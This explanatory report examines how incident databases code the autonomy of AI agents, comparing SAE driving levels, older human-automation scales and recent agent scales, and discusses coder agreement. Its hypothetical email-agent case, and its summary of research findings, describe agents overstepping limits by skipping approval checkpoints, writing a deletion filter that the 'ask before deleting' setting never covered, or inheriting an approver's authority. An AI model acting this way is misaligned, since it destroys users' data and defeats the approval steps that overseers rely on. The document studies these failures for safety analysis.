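# Coding the Autonomy Level of AI Agents in Incident Records, and How Reliable the Codes Are

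## What an autonomy field records and why incident databases want one

An AI incident database collects records of events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Researchers, non-profit groups and public bodies build them, mostly from news stories, court papers and company disclosures, so that people who make, buy or regulate AI can learn from others' failures. The idea comes from older fields. The AI Incident Database cites aviation as an example, where deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), the database's founders also drew on the shared catalogue of software vulnerabilities that security teams use.

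An autonomy field in an incident record records how independently the AI system was acting when things went wrong. The entry is one of a fixed set of levels, which might run from "a person agreed to each action" to "nobody was watching".

The two main public collections are the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC) and the AI Incident Database (AIID). Wang, Zhu and colleagues (*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, 2026) found 2,249 records in AIAAIC and 1,505 in AIID on 17 June 2026. Among 20 AIAAIC and 16 AIID incidents with "agent" in the title, only six appeared in both. The OECD runs a third service that gathers events from the news. It lists about 17,600, including hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to harm.

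### From a news story to a coded level

In a hypothetical case, a consultant asks an email agent to clear old newsletters out of her mailbox. The agent deletes 300 messages, including the only copies of two signed contracts. She complains online, and a technology site runs a story.

An AIID editor who finds the story starts by entering it as a report, with its web address, title, author, dates and full text. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to treat a report as evidence and keep it separate from the incident, since several reports may concern one event. The editor therefore searches for an existing record of the lost contracts and opens a new one only if the search finds none. To qualify, the event must be a specific occurrence involving an identifiable AI system, with harm or a credible near miss and adequate evidence.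 The AI must also have played a causal part, which Atherton and McGregor test by asking whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the system. The editor then writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, and fills in the date, the developer, the deployer, the harmed party and the systems involved.

Nothing in that list records whether the consultant agreed to the deletions. The editor may mention it in the description, but free text is hard to count. Wang and colleagues complain that neither AIAAIC nor AIID records the autonomy level at which an agent ran, or whether a checkpoint existed. That is a fair description of the core records, but researchers can add optional sets of fields, which AIID calls taxonomies. As Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Agent Incident Registry*, one of these, from the Center for Security and Emerging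 Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, includes a judgement about autonomy. When Paeth and colleagues wrote in 2024, only 214 of more than 750 incidents had CSET codes.

The person who fills in an autonomy field, called a coder, reads the reports on an incident and picks a level using a codebook, which defines the levels and gives rules for doubtful cases. According to the AI Incident Database (AIID)'s *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, two CSET annotators classify every incident independently, and a peer review follows. A large language model can also be the coder. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) uses such models to classify AIID incidents, on the grounds that human review becomes impractical as the number of reports grows.

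Once enough records have an autonomy level, anyone can count and compare them. Wang and colleagues did their own coding of 695 incidents from the two collections, rating 453 as low autonomy and 242 as high. They then compared the two groups on each kind of failure.

### Agents and the people around them

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. According to CNIL's *Agentic AI* (2026), an article from the French data protection authority, an OECD report of February 2026 lists around ten definitions. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* gives a short one, which covers any system that perceives its environment and acts on it "with a degree of autonomy", using tools when its goals require them. For coding, it is enough to define an AI agent as an AI system that carries out several steps toward a goal by using tools such as a browser, a file system or a payment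 account. Atherton and McGregor reserve the tag "AI agent systems" for cases where the evidence shows consequential action in several steps, and they don't accept a vendor's label or access to tools alone as a substitute.

An autonomy field records how much a person takes part, which the OECD's phrase leaves open. This depends largely on whether the agent has an approval step, a point at which it must wait for a person to agree before it acts. A message that announces a deletion and disappears after five seconds is not an approval step, because the deletion goes ahead whether or not anyone reads it.

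Engineers and policy writers commonly describe the person's position relative to a loop of decision and action. A human in the loop decides on each action, while a human on the loop watches and can override. When the human is out of the loop, no one is watching or deciding.

The consultant's case can illustrate all three if only her part changes. In the first version, the agent shows her each message and she clicks "approve" 300 times, by the end without reading. In the second, it deletes messages without asking while she watches the list scroll past, with a stop button in reach. In the third, she gives the instruction at night and goes to bed. The agent, the task and the lost contracts are the same in each version, and the core fields of the three records would be identical, including the harmed party. But the sensible fix differs. In the first version, she needs a prompt that makes an unusual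 message stand out from the newsletters. In the second, she needs a slower agent or a stop button that works in time. In the third, she needs an approval step, or at least a trash folder that keeps deleted messages for a month. Wang and colleagues make the general point that what a person can do about a failure depends on how much the agent completes between moments of human involvement.

Even this simple case requires judgment from a coder. If the agent gets through all 300 messages in four seconds, the consultant is watching, but she probably cannot override it. A person who clicks "approve" without reading only nominally decides on each action. A codebook needs rules for such cases, or each coder will make up their own.

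### What the settings allowed and what the agent did

An autonomy level is also ambiguous because it can refer to configured autonomy, which is how independently the product's settings allowed the agent to act, or exercised autonomy, which is how independently the agent acted during the incident.

Suppose the email product has a setting called "ask before deleting", and the consultant has left it on. During the night the agent creates a mail filter that permanently deletes everything from bulk senders. Nobody thought to require approval for filters, so the contracts are deleted too. According to the settings she was in the loop, but she had no chance to approve the deletion. The reverse happens if the setting is off but she distrusts the new tool, tells it to list each batch first, and answers yes or no to every one. Such gaps also occur in real cases. Wang and colleagues observe that an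 agent may skip a checkpoint, that the checkpoint may be missing for the one operation that matters, that the agent may inherit the authority of the person who was supposed to approve, and that people may come to approve requests without checking them.

Both recent coding efforts record exercised autonomy. Kumar and colleagues code the authority the agent exercised in the event, not the product's advertised maximum. Wang and colleagues base their code on the role the people around the agent actually held at the moment of failure, although elsewhere in the same paper they describe autonomy as fixed at deployment, which is closer to configured autonomy.

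Exercised autonomy, the level at which the agent actually operated, is surely the better choice for describing what happened. But using it makes it harder to judge whether approval steps are worth having. In the mail filter incident, the product had an approval step that failed to bind the agent, and a coder who goes by exercised autonomy will group the incident with those involving unsupervised agents. Approval steps then look safer than they are, because incidents in which they failed are counted as unsupervised. A similar problem occurs in drug trials, where leaving out patients who stopped taking the drug tends to make it look better than it is. A company choosing default settings needs the configured level, while an investigator reconstructing an incident needs the exercised level, and a single field can record only one of them.

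### Agreement between coders and truth of the code

Reliability is the degree to which independent coders give the same record the same code, and validity is the degree to which that code matches what happened. The two are easy to confuse because high agreement between coders looks like proof that the codes are accurate.

In the version where the consultant clicked "approve" 300 times, she is embarrassed and leaves the clicking out of her complaint, and the reporter writes that the agent wiped her mailbox "on its own". Two coders read the article separately and both enter "out of the loop", which is wrong even though they agree perfectly. Ten more coders would not help, because they would all be reading the same article. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement corrected for chance, would not reveal the error either.

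When two coders disagree, at least one of them is wrong, provided the codebook allows only one right answer. For example, one coder might enter "on the loop" because the consultant was at her desk, while another enters "out of the loop" because the consultant had a different window open. Low reliability therefore limits how valid the codes can be, although coders who agree may still be wrong.

People who maintain these databases acknowledge that their records have limited validity. Atherton and McGregor's governing principle is that AIID records publicly documented allegations and does not independently adjudicate every factual claim. Kumar and colleagues require a verbatim quotation from a source for every record, but note that a quotation establishes that somebody made a claim and does not validate every detail of it. An autonomy code is therefore, at best, a correct reading of what the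 public sources contain.

### What users of the data hope to learn

Governments, safety test designers and people who deploy agents want different things from the autonomy field. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) describe the purpose of shared reporting as helping governments identify high-risk systems and understand current and future risks. The 88 candidate criteria they collected from existing schemes covered, among other things, a system's "action autonomy level". Test designers want to know which kinds of failure have already happened in public but are missing from their tests, a use that Kumar and colleagues have in mind. People who deploy agents must decide whether to let the agent run to the end and read its report or to review and approve every step, a choice that Wang and colleagues describe as often forced.

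An autonomy field can reveal patterns that the core record would hide. Among the incidents that Wang and colleagues coded, 60 involved a visible failure that nobody had a meaningful opportunity to stop, and 54 of those were at high autonomy. Some of this probably follows from the definitions, because a person who takes part in every contribution will usually have a chance to object. By contrast, only five of the 54 incidents in which people came to depend on a system emotionally or for their judgement were at high autonomy. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion about how common either failure is in use.

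Most readers would like to know whether agents that wait for approval do less damage. The two bands in that study cannot show this, because the high band includes both agents that act after a person approves a proposal and agents that a person merely observes. Kumar and colleagues use four levels, and their figures appear to show that agents that wait for approval do less damage. Among the cases where a generative system itself acted, a real party suffered a consequence in two of 25 records at the approval-gated level (8%) and in 32 of 59 at the fully autonomous level (54%).

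The credibility of such a comparison depends on whether coders can determine the autonomy level from public reports, whether coders working separately enter the same level, and whether correct levels would be enough to support the comparison.

Wang and colleagues settled for two autonomy bands because incident reports rarely document approval requirements and similar properties consistently enough for finer ones. A test can measure how well coders agree, but only if they work without seeing each other's answers.

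Perfect codes would not settle the third question. Kumar and colleagues decline to interpret their percentages as an effect of autonomy. Of the 25 approval-gated records, 23 came from research demonstrations or responsibly disclosed flaws, which seldom have a victim at any autonomy level. Editors' choices also affect the counts. AIID added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, including 11 in a group for agentic systems, cybersecurity and operational misuse. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) warns that such clusters partly reflect what he happened to research, including a deliberate search through older news from Kosovo.

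Some events never reach a database. If the consultant reads the prompt, notices the contracts and clicks "no", the approval step has prevented an incident and no reporter hears of it. Incident databases also don't record how many agents are in use, which is why Atherton and McGregor advise against presenting incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure. If 900 email agents that wait for approval had 18 incidents, and 100 that do not wait had six, the approval-gated agents would have three times as many records but a third of the incident rate (2% versus 6%).

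## The driving-automation levels and what they take for granted

The levels of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5, are a well-known predecessor of the graded scales for AI agents. SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and truck industries, first published them in 2014. US crash reporting relies on the April 2021 edition, SAE International's *J3016* (2021), and a revised edition appeared in September 2026.

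### Who does what behind the wheel

The levels divide up what engineers call the dynamic driving task, the moment-to-moment work of steering, accelerating, braking, watching the road and reacting to it. The task does not include deciding where to go or when to leave. A system counts as driving automation only if it performs some of the task continuously. Emergency braking acts for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged, so a car with only that feature is at Level 0.

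A system's level depends on who steers and controls speed, who watches the road and responds, who takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits, and under what conditions the system may run. SAE International counts five criteria because it splits the first into two, whether the system handles either steering or speed and whether it handles both.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Taking over | Conditions |
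|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system share | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | Person, when alerted | Limited |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The driver's role changes most between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 system steers and keeps its distance from other cars on the highway, but the driver must watch the whole time and correct its mistakes. At Level 3 the driver may stop watching, but must be ready to drive when the car alerts her or when something has obviously broken. At Level 4 nobody has to be ready to take over. If the system fails or reaches conditions it can't handle, it brings the car to a "minimal risk condition", for example by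 parking on the shoulder with the hazard lights on. Level 5 differs from Level 4 only in that the system can drive wherever a typically skilled person could.

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed for, which can include road types, speeds, weather and a geographical area. SAE International concedes that these conditions are a separate dimension from the division of roles, and that the levels combine the two for simplicity. A higher-level system is therefore not necessarily harder to build. A Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build than a Level 4 airport shuttle on an enclosed track, a kind of system that has operated for decades.

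### A level belongs to an engaged feature

One car can offer adaptive cruise control at Level 1, highway assistance at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and automated valet parking at Level 4, and its driver can switch them all off. The level therefore applies to the feature engaged at a given moment rather than to the car itself. The new edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), keeps this rule.

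The level also describes the role the manufacturer designed for the person, whatever they actually do. Someone who falls asleep while a Level 3 feature is driving is still the "fallback-ready user" in the 2021 edition's terms. A Level 4 prototype is still Level 4 when a trained driver watches it constantly during road tests. SAE International states that levels are "assigned, rather than measured", and that no set of tests could conclusively establish one.

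In the terms used for agents, an SAE level is the configured autonomy of whichever feature was running. The two recent efforts to code agent incidents record exercised autonomy, so their levels resemble SAE's but measure something different. By SAE's logic, the consultant who approved deletions without reading them was in the loop, because the product gave her that role and she neglected it. A coder of exercised autonomy might decide she was not. Mixing the two approaches can produce contradictions even for cars. For one crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, the database code conflicts with the system's SAE level.

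SAE International calls the levels nominal, meaning that the numbers serve as names, and it rules out fractions such as 2.5. An average level across a set of crashes would therefore be meaningless. A level does not measure quality or safety, so Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2. The chair of the committee behind J3016 told the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) that the scheme is a convention and "could be other than it is".

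J3016 also avoids the word "autonomous". Some people reserve it for Level 5 and others apply it to every level, and it obscures whether a vehicle depends on outside help. Anyone who names a database field "autonomy" faces the same confusion and has to define the term.

### How US crash reporting uses the levels

The US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report certain crashes involving vehicles with driving automation since 2021. In a comment to the agency, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026) called this the only national crash-reporting requirement for such vehicles. The version in force since 16 June 2025 is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

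The order reduces the six levels to two reporting categories: Level 2 driver assistance and automated driving systems (Levels 3, 4 and 5). Crashes with only a Level 1 feature engaged are outside the order. In its May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), NHTSA treats the specific SAE level as something it can obtain later if it investigates.

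NHTSA counts a crash if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the end of the crash. "Engaged" includes an attempt to switch the system on that the car rejected. A driver who turns off highway assistance and hits a barrier 20 seconds later therefore appears in the data as a Level 2 crash, even though she was steering. NHTSA defends the window by saying that handing over control takes time and that drivers can be confused about which mode they are in. The window is a sensible way to avoid missing defects, but it means the category doesn't establish who was driving at impact.

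The automated category includes vehicles that a person was watching. NHTSA defines an automated driving system "regardless of the presence of a safety operator" and includes prototypes, so a driverless taxi and a test car with an engineer ready to take the wheel are in the same category.

The manufacturers and operators named in the order, of which there were 106 in May 2026, must report crashes, but car owners do not have to. A company must file a report once it receives information about a reportable crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the facts. For both categories, the report is due within five days if someone died or went to hospital, an air bag deployed, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, a report is also due within five days if a vehicle was towed, and many crashes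 with only property damage require a monthly report.

These unequal thresholds make the totals misleading to compare. NHTSA expects about 5,425 initial crash reports a year for automated driving systems and 3,704 for Level 2, but 2,615 of the reports on automated systems are monthly ones, for minor crashes that nobody has to report at Level 2. Without them, the automated total falls to 2,810, below the Level 2 total, so the higher original figure doesn't show that cars crash more when the system does all the driving. The thresholds still differ after this adjustment, since the 2,810 include crashes that qualified only because of a tow.

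Under earlier versions of the order, some companies also misreported Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, and others did the reverse, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. The agency is still working with them to correct the records. These companies had access to design documents and engineers, and had only two categories to choose from. A coder choosing among four or five levels from a newspaper article should expect to make more errors.

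### Unequal data and missing miles

NHTSA warns users of the data not to treat the reported crashes as statistically representative, and to be cautious when comparing companies. One reason is that companies learn about crashes in different ways. Automated driving systems tend to record a lot of data and transmit it quickly. Level 2 cars mostly belong to private owners, and many record little about whether the system was on or cannot send that information to the manufacturer. If the owner doesn't mention the system, the crash may never enter the data. NHTSA notes that a manufacturer with better telemetry (data that vehicles send back automatically) may report more crashes simply because it knows about more of them.

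Companies also don't have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. Some commenters on the order in 2026 wanted changes of this kind, but NHTSA declined to add mileage. It describes the order as an early-warning mechanism for finding defects, which was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. Finding defects doesn't require a crash rate, because a single well-described crash can be enough to start an investigation.

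Mileage data alone would not make the comparison fair, because makers may detect different shares of their crashes. In a hypothetical case, cars from maker A travel 100 million miles with a Level 2 feature engaged and have 50 reportable crashes, all of which A detects by telemetry. Cars from maker B travel 20 million miles and have 20 such crashes, but B relies on owners' complaints and learns of only eight. The public data would then show 0.5 crashes per million miles for A and 0.4 for B, making B look slightly safer even though its true rate is 1.0, twice that of A.

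The published reports also have gaps, because companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation feature, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, and the crash narrative. An outside researcher may therefore know that a system was engaged but not whether it was running in conditions it was designed for.

### Which questions still work for agents

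The SAE levels are based on several questions. The one about who watches and responds transfers best to software agents. The question of who performs the action also transfers, but the answer is the same for nearly all agents. The questions about takeover and operating conditions need so much reworking that an agent scale cannot use the SAE answers as they are.

In driving, who performs the action can be graded because steering and speed are two parts of one continuous task, but an agent's work has no such fixed parts. The email agent might search, sort, delete and write a filter within a minute, and a person could be closely involved in one step and absent from the next. Asking who performs the action does separate an assistant that drafts a command for a person to run from an agent that runs it. But nearly all agents would get the same answer, because any system that meets the definition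 of an agent already acts through tools.

SAE also leaves destinations and trip planning out of the driving task, even when software handles them. With agents, harm often starts with the equivalent decisions. The consultant asked for a tidier mailbox, and the agent decided that this called for a permanent filter. A scale that ignored planning would not capture that decision, which was the most independent thing the agent did.

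Watching and responding matter as much for an agent as for a car. A consultant with a stop button in reach resembles the driver of a Level 2 car, but only if the button stops the agent in time. SAE International specifies that a Level 2 system disengages immediately when the driver asks. For agents, a coder has to establish that someone was watching and had time to intervene.

None of the SAE questions concerns whether a person approved an action before it happened, because a car that waited for approval of every steering correction would leave the road. Software can often wait hours for approval, and this step may be the most useful safeguard an agent has. None of the six levels includes it, so none corresponds to a human in the loop in the sense used for agents. Anyone adapting the levels to agents has to add a question about prior approval.

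Takeover after a failure is possible only if the system or the person can tell that something has failed. A Level 3 car must detect that it is about to leave its operating conditions and alert the person in time. When the email agent deleted the contracts, no component had malfunctioned and the deletion had succeeded as far as the software could detect, so nothing triggered a handover. The takeover question is still useful for agents that stop and ask for help, but it will have no answer in many incidents.

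Treating an unattended agent as Level 4 to fill that gap would be a mistake. A Level 4 passenger can sleep because the manufacturer designed the system to reach a minimal risk condition without her. When the consultant goes to bed, she removes the supervision, but her agent is no more able to reach a safe state on its own. Even stopping may be unsafe, because an agent that halts halfway through moving a customer database can leave two incomplete copies.

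An agent's closest equivalent to operating conditions is its permissions, such as the folders it can open or the amount it can spend. SAE International expects driving features at Levels 3 and 4 to monitor their own limits and run only within them. An agent's limits may change while it works, for instance when a user tires of prompts and clicks "always allow". The distinction between Levels 4 and 5 doesn't apply to agents, because software work has no equivalent of all the roads a typically skilled person can drive. When people call an agent fully autonomous, they usually mean that it doesn't wait for approval, but it may have access to only one folder. It would be clearer to record permissions separately from the person's role, especially since SAE treats operating conditions and the person's role as distinct.

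Two of SAE's rules are worth borrowing even where its levels are not. First, SAE assigns a level to the engaged feature, which suggests coding the mode in force when the agent took the harmful action, rather than the mode described in the product's brochure or set at the start of the session. Second, SAE counts a remote worker who shows a stuck driverless car a path around roadworks as assisting the car, not driving it. Similarly, a user who answers the agent's question about which newsletters to clear has given guidance, and a coder should not count that as approval of each deletion.

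Even with these rules, a coder has to know whose role to code. SAE defines every user's role as driver, fallback-ready user or passenger, and its categories also cover people who operate or assist a vehicle remotely. In an office, one employee may write the agent's instructions, an administrator may set its permissions, and a colleague may receive the notifications. If the agent runs on a schedule, there may be nobody present whose role can be coded.

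The last difference is in the records. Many cars log whether a feature was engaged, and NHTSA can order companies to report what they know. An agent's logs usually stay with the user, the company that deployed it or the vendor, and the editors of public incident databases have no power to demand them. A coder reading about the lost contracts, like a manufacturer without telemetry, has to rely largely on what people mention about the automation.

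## Scales made for AI agents and the facts each one requires

The scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) predates the SAE levels by decades and includes human approval. It describes ten ways to divide decisions between a person and a computer that together control a remote undersea vehicle. At Level 1 the person does everything, and at Level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person.

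The levels in the middle matter most for coding incidents. At Level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the person approves. At Level 6, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. At Level 7, it acts and then always informs the person.

The consultant whose email agent deleted two contracts would have had different chances to stop it at Levels 5, 6 and 7. At Level 5, the agent would show her a batch of messages and wait for her approval before deleting them. At Level 6, it would show her the same batch and delete it after a countdown unless she objected. At Level 7, it would delete the batch and then send her a list. If she didn't respond, the agent would delete the contracts at Levels 6 and 7 but not at Level 5. To tell these levels apart, a coder has to know whether the agent informed her before or after it acted, and what it would have done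 if she hadn't answered. If a reporter writes only that the agent "notified" her, the coder can't determine either fact.

Most people know the scale from a ten-line summary. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, note that the original table ran to three pages and listed the person's functions, such as approving an action, separately from the computer's, such as selecting and starting one. Its title also limited the levels to "a single elemental decisive step". An agent that clears a mailbox takes hundreds of such steps, perhaps at different levels, so a coder again has to code the step that did the harm. Otherwise the level depends on how broadly each coder defines the task, and Johnson and colleagues note that virtually any machine counts as fully autonomous if the task is small enough.

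They also doubt that the levels form a true ranking. A computer that only offers options ranks near the bottom of the scale, but that rank is misleading if the computer filters the options and the person has no other way to learn what they are.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) addresses part of this problem by separating four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A designer can automate each function to a different degree, so one system can have several levels at once. Suppose the email agent reads every message and labels 300 of them as newsletters without consulting anyone, including two contracts that it mislabels. It then asks "Delete 300 newsletters?" and waits. Its action is at Level 5, but its reading and labelling are close to Level 10. The mailbox owner controlled the deletion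 but had no part in the labelling mistake.

If the record has only one field for the level, the coder has to choose between those levels. The level of the action is more useful for recording the human's part, because she could have saved the contracts at that point, but it doesn't explain why her approval failed to save them.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) presents the best-known recent scale for AI agents. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, and it names each level after the user's role. The table lists the controls the paper requires at each level and the fact a coder would need to assign that level.

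| Level and user's role | Controls the user must have | Fact a coder needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | Manages the planning, and invokes the agent or approves before it acts | Whether the agent acted only on request, within the person's own plan |
| 2, collaborator | Can take control from the agent and hand it back, and sees shared progress | Whether the person could take over the agent's part of the work |
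| 3, consultant | Can give detailed feedback as well as simple approval | Whether the agent led the work and sought the person's knowledge or preferences |
| 4, approver | Approves consequential actions and can set when the agent must ask | Which actions would have made the agent stop and wait |
| 5, observer | Has an emergency off switch | Whether the person had any way to intervene short of shutting the agent down |

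Feng and colleagues illustrate the five levels with the same model, tools, computer and request, which is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At Level 1 the user plans the research, while the agent suggests search queries and summarizes reports when asked. At Level 2 the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. She keeps the data analysis for herself and can take over if the agent starts inventing references. At Level 3 the agent plans and does most of the work, and asks her which areas of the literature to explore. She can request changes but may have no way to make them herself. At Level 4 she sees the plan, but the agent doesn't ask for her opinion of it and contacts her only when it needs something like a password or a confirmation. At Level 5 the agent writes the whole report and works around obstacles on its own.

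These descriptions are clear enough for a designer, but neighbouring levels can look alike in an incident. Levels 1 and 2 are easy to confuse when a person gives many small instructions, because the coder can't tell whether the agent also did work of its own between instructions. Levels 2 and 3 differ in whether the user could take over, but a user who could have done so and didn't leaves no sign of it.

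The difference between Levels 3 and 4 depends on the kind of question the agent asked. In Feng and colleagues' example, a Level 3 agent may ask the user to describe the report she wants, while a Level 4 agent chooses a bullet-pointed document and asks her to confirm. A reporter could fairly describe either as "checking with the user".

Approval does not identify a level on this scale, because it is a required control at both Level 1 and Level 4. The mailbox case best matches Level 4, the second highest, because the agent planned the work and chose the messages. Most people would still call this low autonomy, because the owner approved every deletion, clicking "approve" 300 times. A coder who knows only that she approved the deletions could reasonably enter 1 or 4.

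### Approver or observer

The boundary between Levels 4 and 5 is the most troublesome. A Level 4 agent contacts the user only if it gets stuck or reaches an action that needs approval. If neither happens, it works from start to finish without contacting anyone, as a Level 5 agent would, and the difference lies in what it would have done if it had got stuck or reached such an action.

For instance, the mailbox owner's agent might ask before spending money but not before deleting messages. One night it clears the mailbox, including her contracts, and makes no purchases. She was an approver by design, although she had no say in the deletion. Even a complete transcript of the night would not show that she was an approver, because it would contain no request for approval. The coder needs the list of actions that required approval.

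That list may not be enough either if the agent has to judge which actions are consequential. Feng and colleagues leave open how it could make that judgment reliably, and how designers could prevent "meaningless rubber stamping" by users who have stopped paying attention.

Level 5 is also narrower than the usual meaning of "fully autonomous". Feng and colleagues reserve it for agents that give the user no means of involvement except an off switch. The mailbox owner was asleep while her agent worked, but it was not a Level 5 agent if she could have sent it a message telling it to leave the law firm's emails alone.

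The name "observer" adds to the confusion because it suggests that somebody is watching. At Level 5 the user can monitor the agent through its logs but doesn't have to. The level therefore covers both a person on the loop, ready to switch the agent off, and a person out of the loop. Restatements of the scale can blur it further. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses the five levels to sort a company's internal agents by risk, describes the observer as able only to monitor. A coder using that wording might rule out Level 5 because the user shut the agent down, even though the original definition requires that the user be able to do so.

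Feng and colleagues define the "user" as whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI agent. An agent that waits for a supervising agent's approval therefore fits Level 4 even if no person is involved. This definition suits engineers who build systems out of several agents, but if an incident database records the human's part, the coder must also establish that the approver was a person.

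### Autonomy, capability and the word "consultant"

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before each action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple task. Feng and colleagues describe a weak but highly autonomous agent that can use only a calculator and processes large volumes of calculations in the background, unsupervised.

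Feng and colleagues are right to treat autonomy and capability as distinct. A coder should not enter a higher autonomy level just because the model was powerful or the damage was great. Feng and colleagues do accept that capability can influence autonomy, since few people would leave an agent alone with work it usually gets wrong.

The test that Feng and colleagues propose for measuring autonomy fits this claim badly, because the amount of help an agent needs to succeed is largely a measure of capability. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and it counts as Level 5 if its success rate reaches a chosen threshold. Otherwise, a user helps a little more in each round until the agent succeeds, and the help it needed determines its level. But an agent designed to pause for approval may be able to finish without it, and a badly made agent may fail even though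 it offers no way for a user to help. Feng and colleagues offer the procedure as a sketch and don't report testing whether two graders would reach the same level with it.

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), a paper on progress towards artificial general intelligence, Morris and colleagues suggest that higher levels of autonomy become possible as capability grows, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures. They name their levels after the AI's role, which is a tool at Level 1, a consultant at Level 2, a collaborator at Level 3 and an expert at Level 4. Their descriptions correspond roughly to the user's roles as follows.

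| Who leads the work | Feng and colleagues | Morris and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The person, who calls on the AI when she wants it | Level 1, user as operator | Level 2, AI as consultant |
| Both together | Level 2, user as collaborator | Level 3, AI as collaborator |
| The AI, with guidance from the person | Level 3, user as consultant | Level 4, AI as expert |

"Consultant" means nearly opposite things on the two scales. Morris and colleagues use it for an AI that takes a substantive role only when a person invokes it, but Feng and colleagues use it for a person whom the agent asks for advice while running the work.

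A database might use Feng and colleagues' levels, which are named for the person's role, and later group levels 1 and 2 as low autonomy and 3 to 5 as high. If an accountant asks an AI system to check one formula and it corrupts her spreadsheet, the record belongs in the low group, because the accountant was the operator. But a coder who knows the other scale, which names the AI's role, might decide that the AI was a consultant and pick "consultant" from the menu, which puts the record in the high group. Two coders could therefore agree completely about what happened and still enter opposite codes. A bare "Level 3" is also ambiguous, because it means joint work on one scale and an agent in the lead on the other. A menu entry such as "agent led, person advised" would avoid both errors.

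### Grading actual products

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the five user roles to 30 widely used products. Feng helped create the scale, so the team was familiar with its definitions. The graders relied on public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with developers, and did not test how the agents behaved.

Many products received a range of levels. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for work with code and files, is at Levels 1 to 4. By default it asks permission before it edits files or runs commands, but in auto-approve mode it can take several steps without asking. ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a person's behalf, is at Levels 2 to 4. HubSpot's Breeze, a tool companies use to build agents, is at Levels 1 to 3 while a person designs the agent and at Level 5 once the agent runs on automatic triggers. Perplexity's Comet browser is at Levels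 4 to 5 because its graders did not settle whether its user is an approver (Level 4) or an observer (Level 5).

The ranges are reasonable, but they mean that an incident coder can infer little about an agent's level from the product's name. If a news story includes the name Claude Code but not the mode, every level except observer remains possible. The Index's grades also apply to the most capable version of an agent that a user could readily set up, which may be more autonomous than the version in a particular incident. Some products also fit the definitions poorly. Level 5 requires an off switch, but Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop Breeze agents.

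The Index does not report how well graders agreed on autonomy. At least one other annotator reviewed each entry, and the team resolved discrepancies in 37 of 1,350 fields, or 2.7%, through discussion. That figure covers 45 fields for each product, including easy ones such as the developer's name and website, so the overall rate would look low even if most of the discrepancies concerned autonomy. Reviewing an existing answer is also a weaker test of agreement than having a second person grade the product without seeing the first answer.

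Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, did measure agreement, with a narrower method. Three researchers inspected the source code of ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for AI agents, and graded each on five attributes with three levels. For human involvement, they looked mainly at a setting with the values "always", "terminate" and "never". They gave the lowest grade to agents that always consult a person, the middle grade to agents that consult a person about when to stop or that mix settings, and the highest grade to agents that never consult anyone. Seven of the ten applications received the highest grade.

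The researchers calculated Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters. It was 0.64 overall and 0.65 for human involvement, which they call substantial agreement, but only 0.47 for observability (how well a user can see what the system is doing) and 0.30 for the range of actions the system can take. These figures are imprecise because they come from only ten applications. Still, the raters fell well short of perfect agreement on human involvement, even though they had the code in front of them and only three grades to choose from.

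This is difficult partly because the setting doesn't fully determine the person's role. With "always", an agent asks for input after every step, but it may continue after a delay if the developer has set an automatic reply. "Always" therefore covers both of Sheridan and Verplank's middle cases, in which the agent either waits for approval or goes ahead unless someone objects in time.

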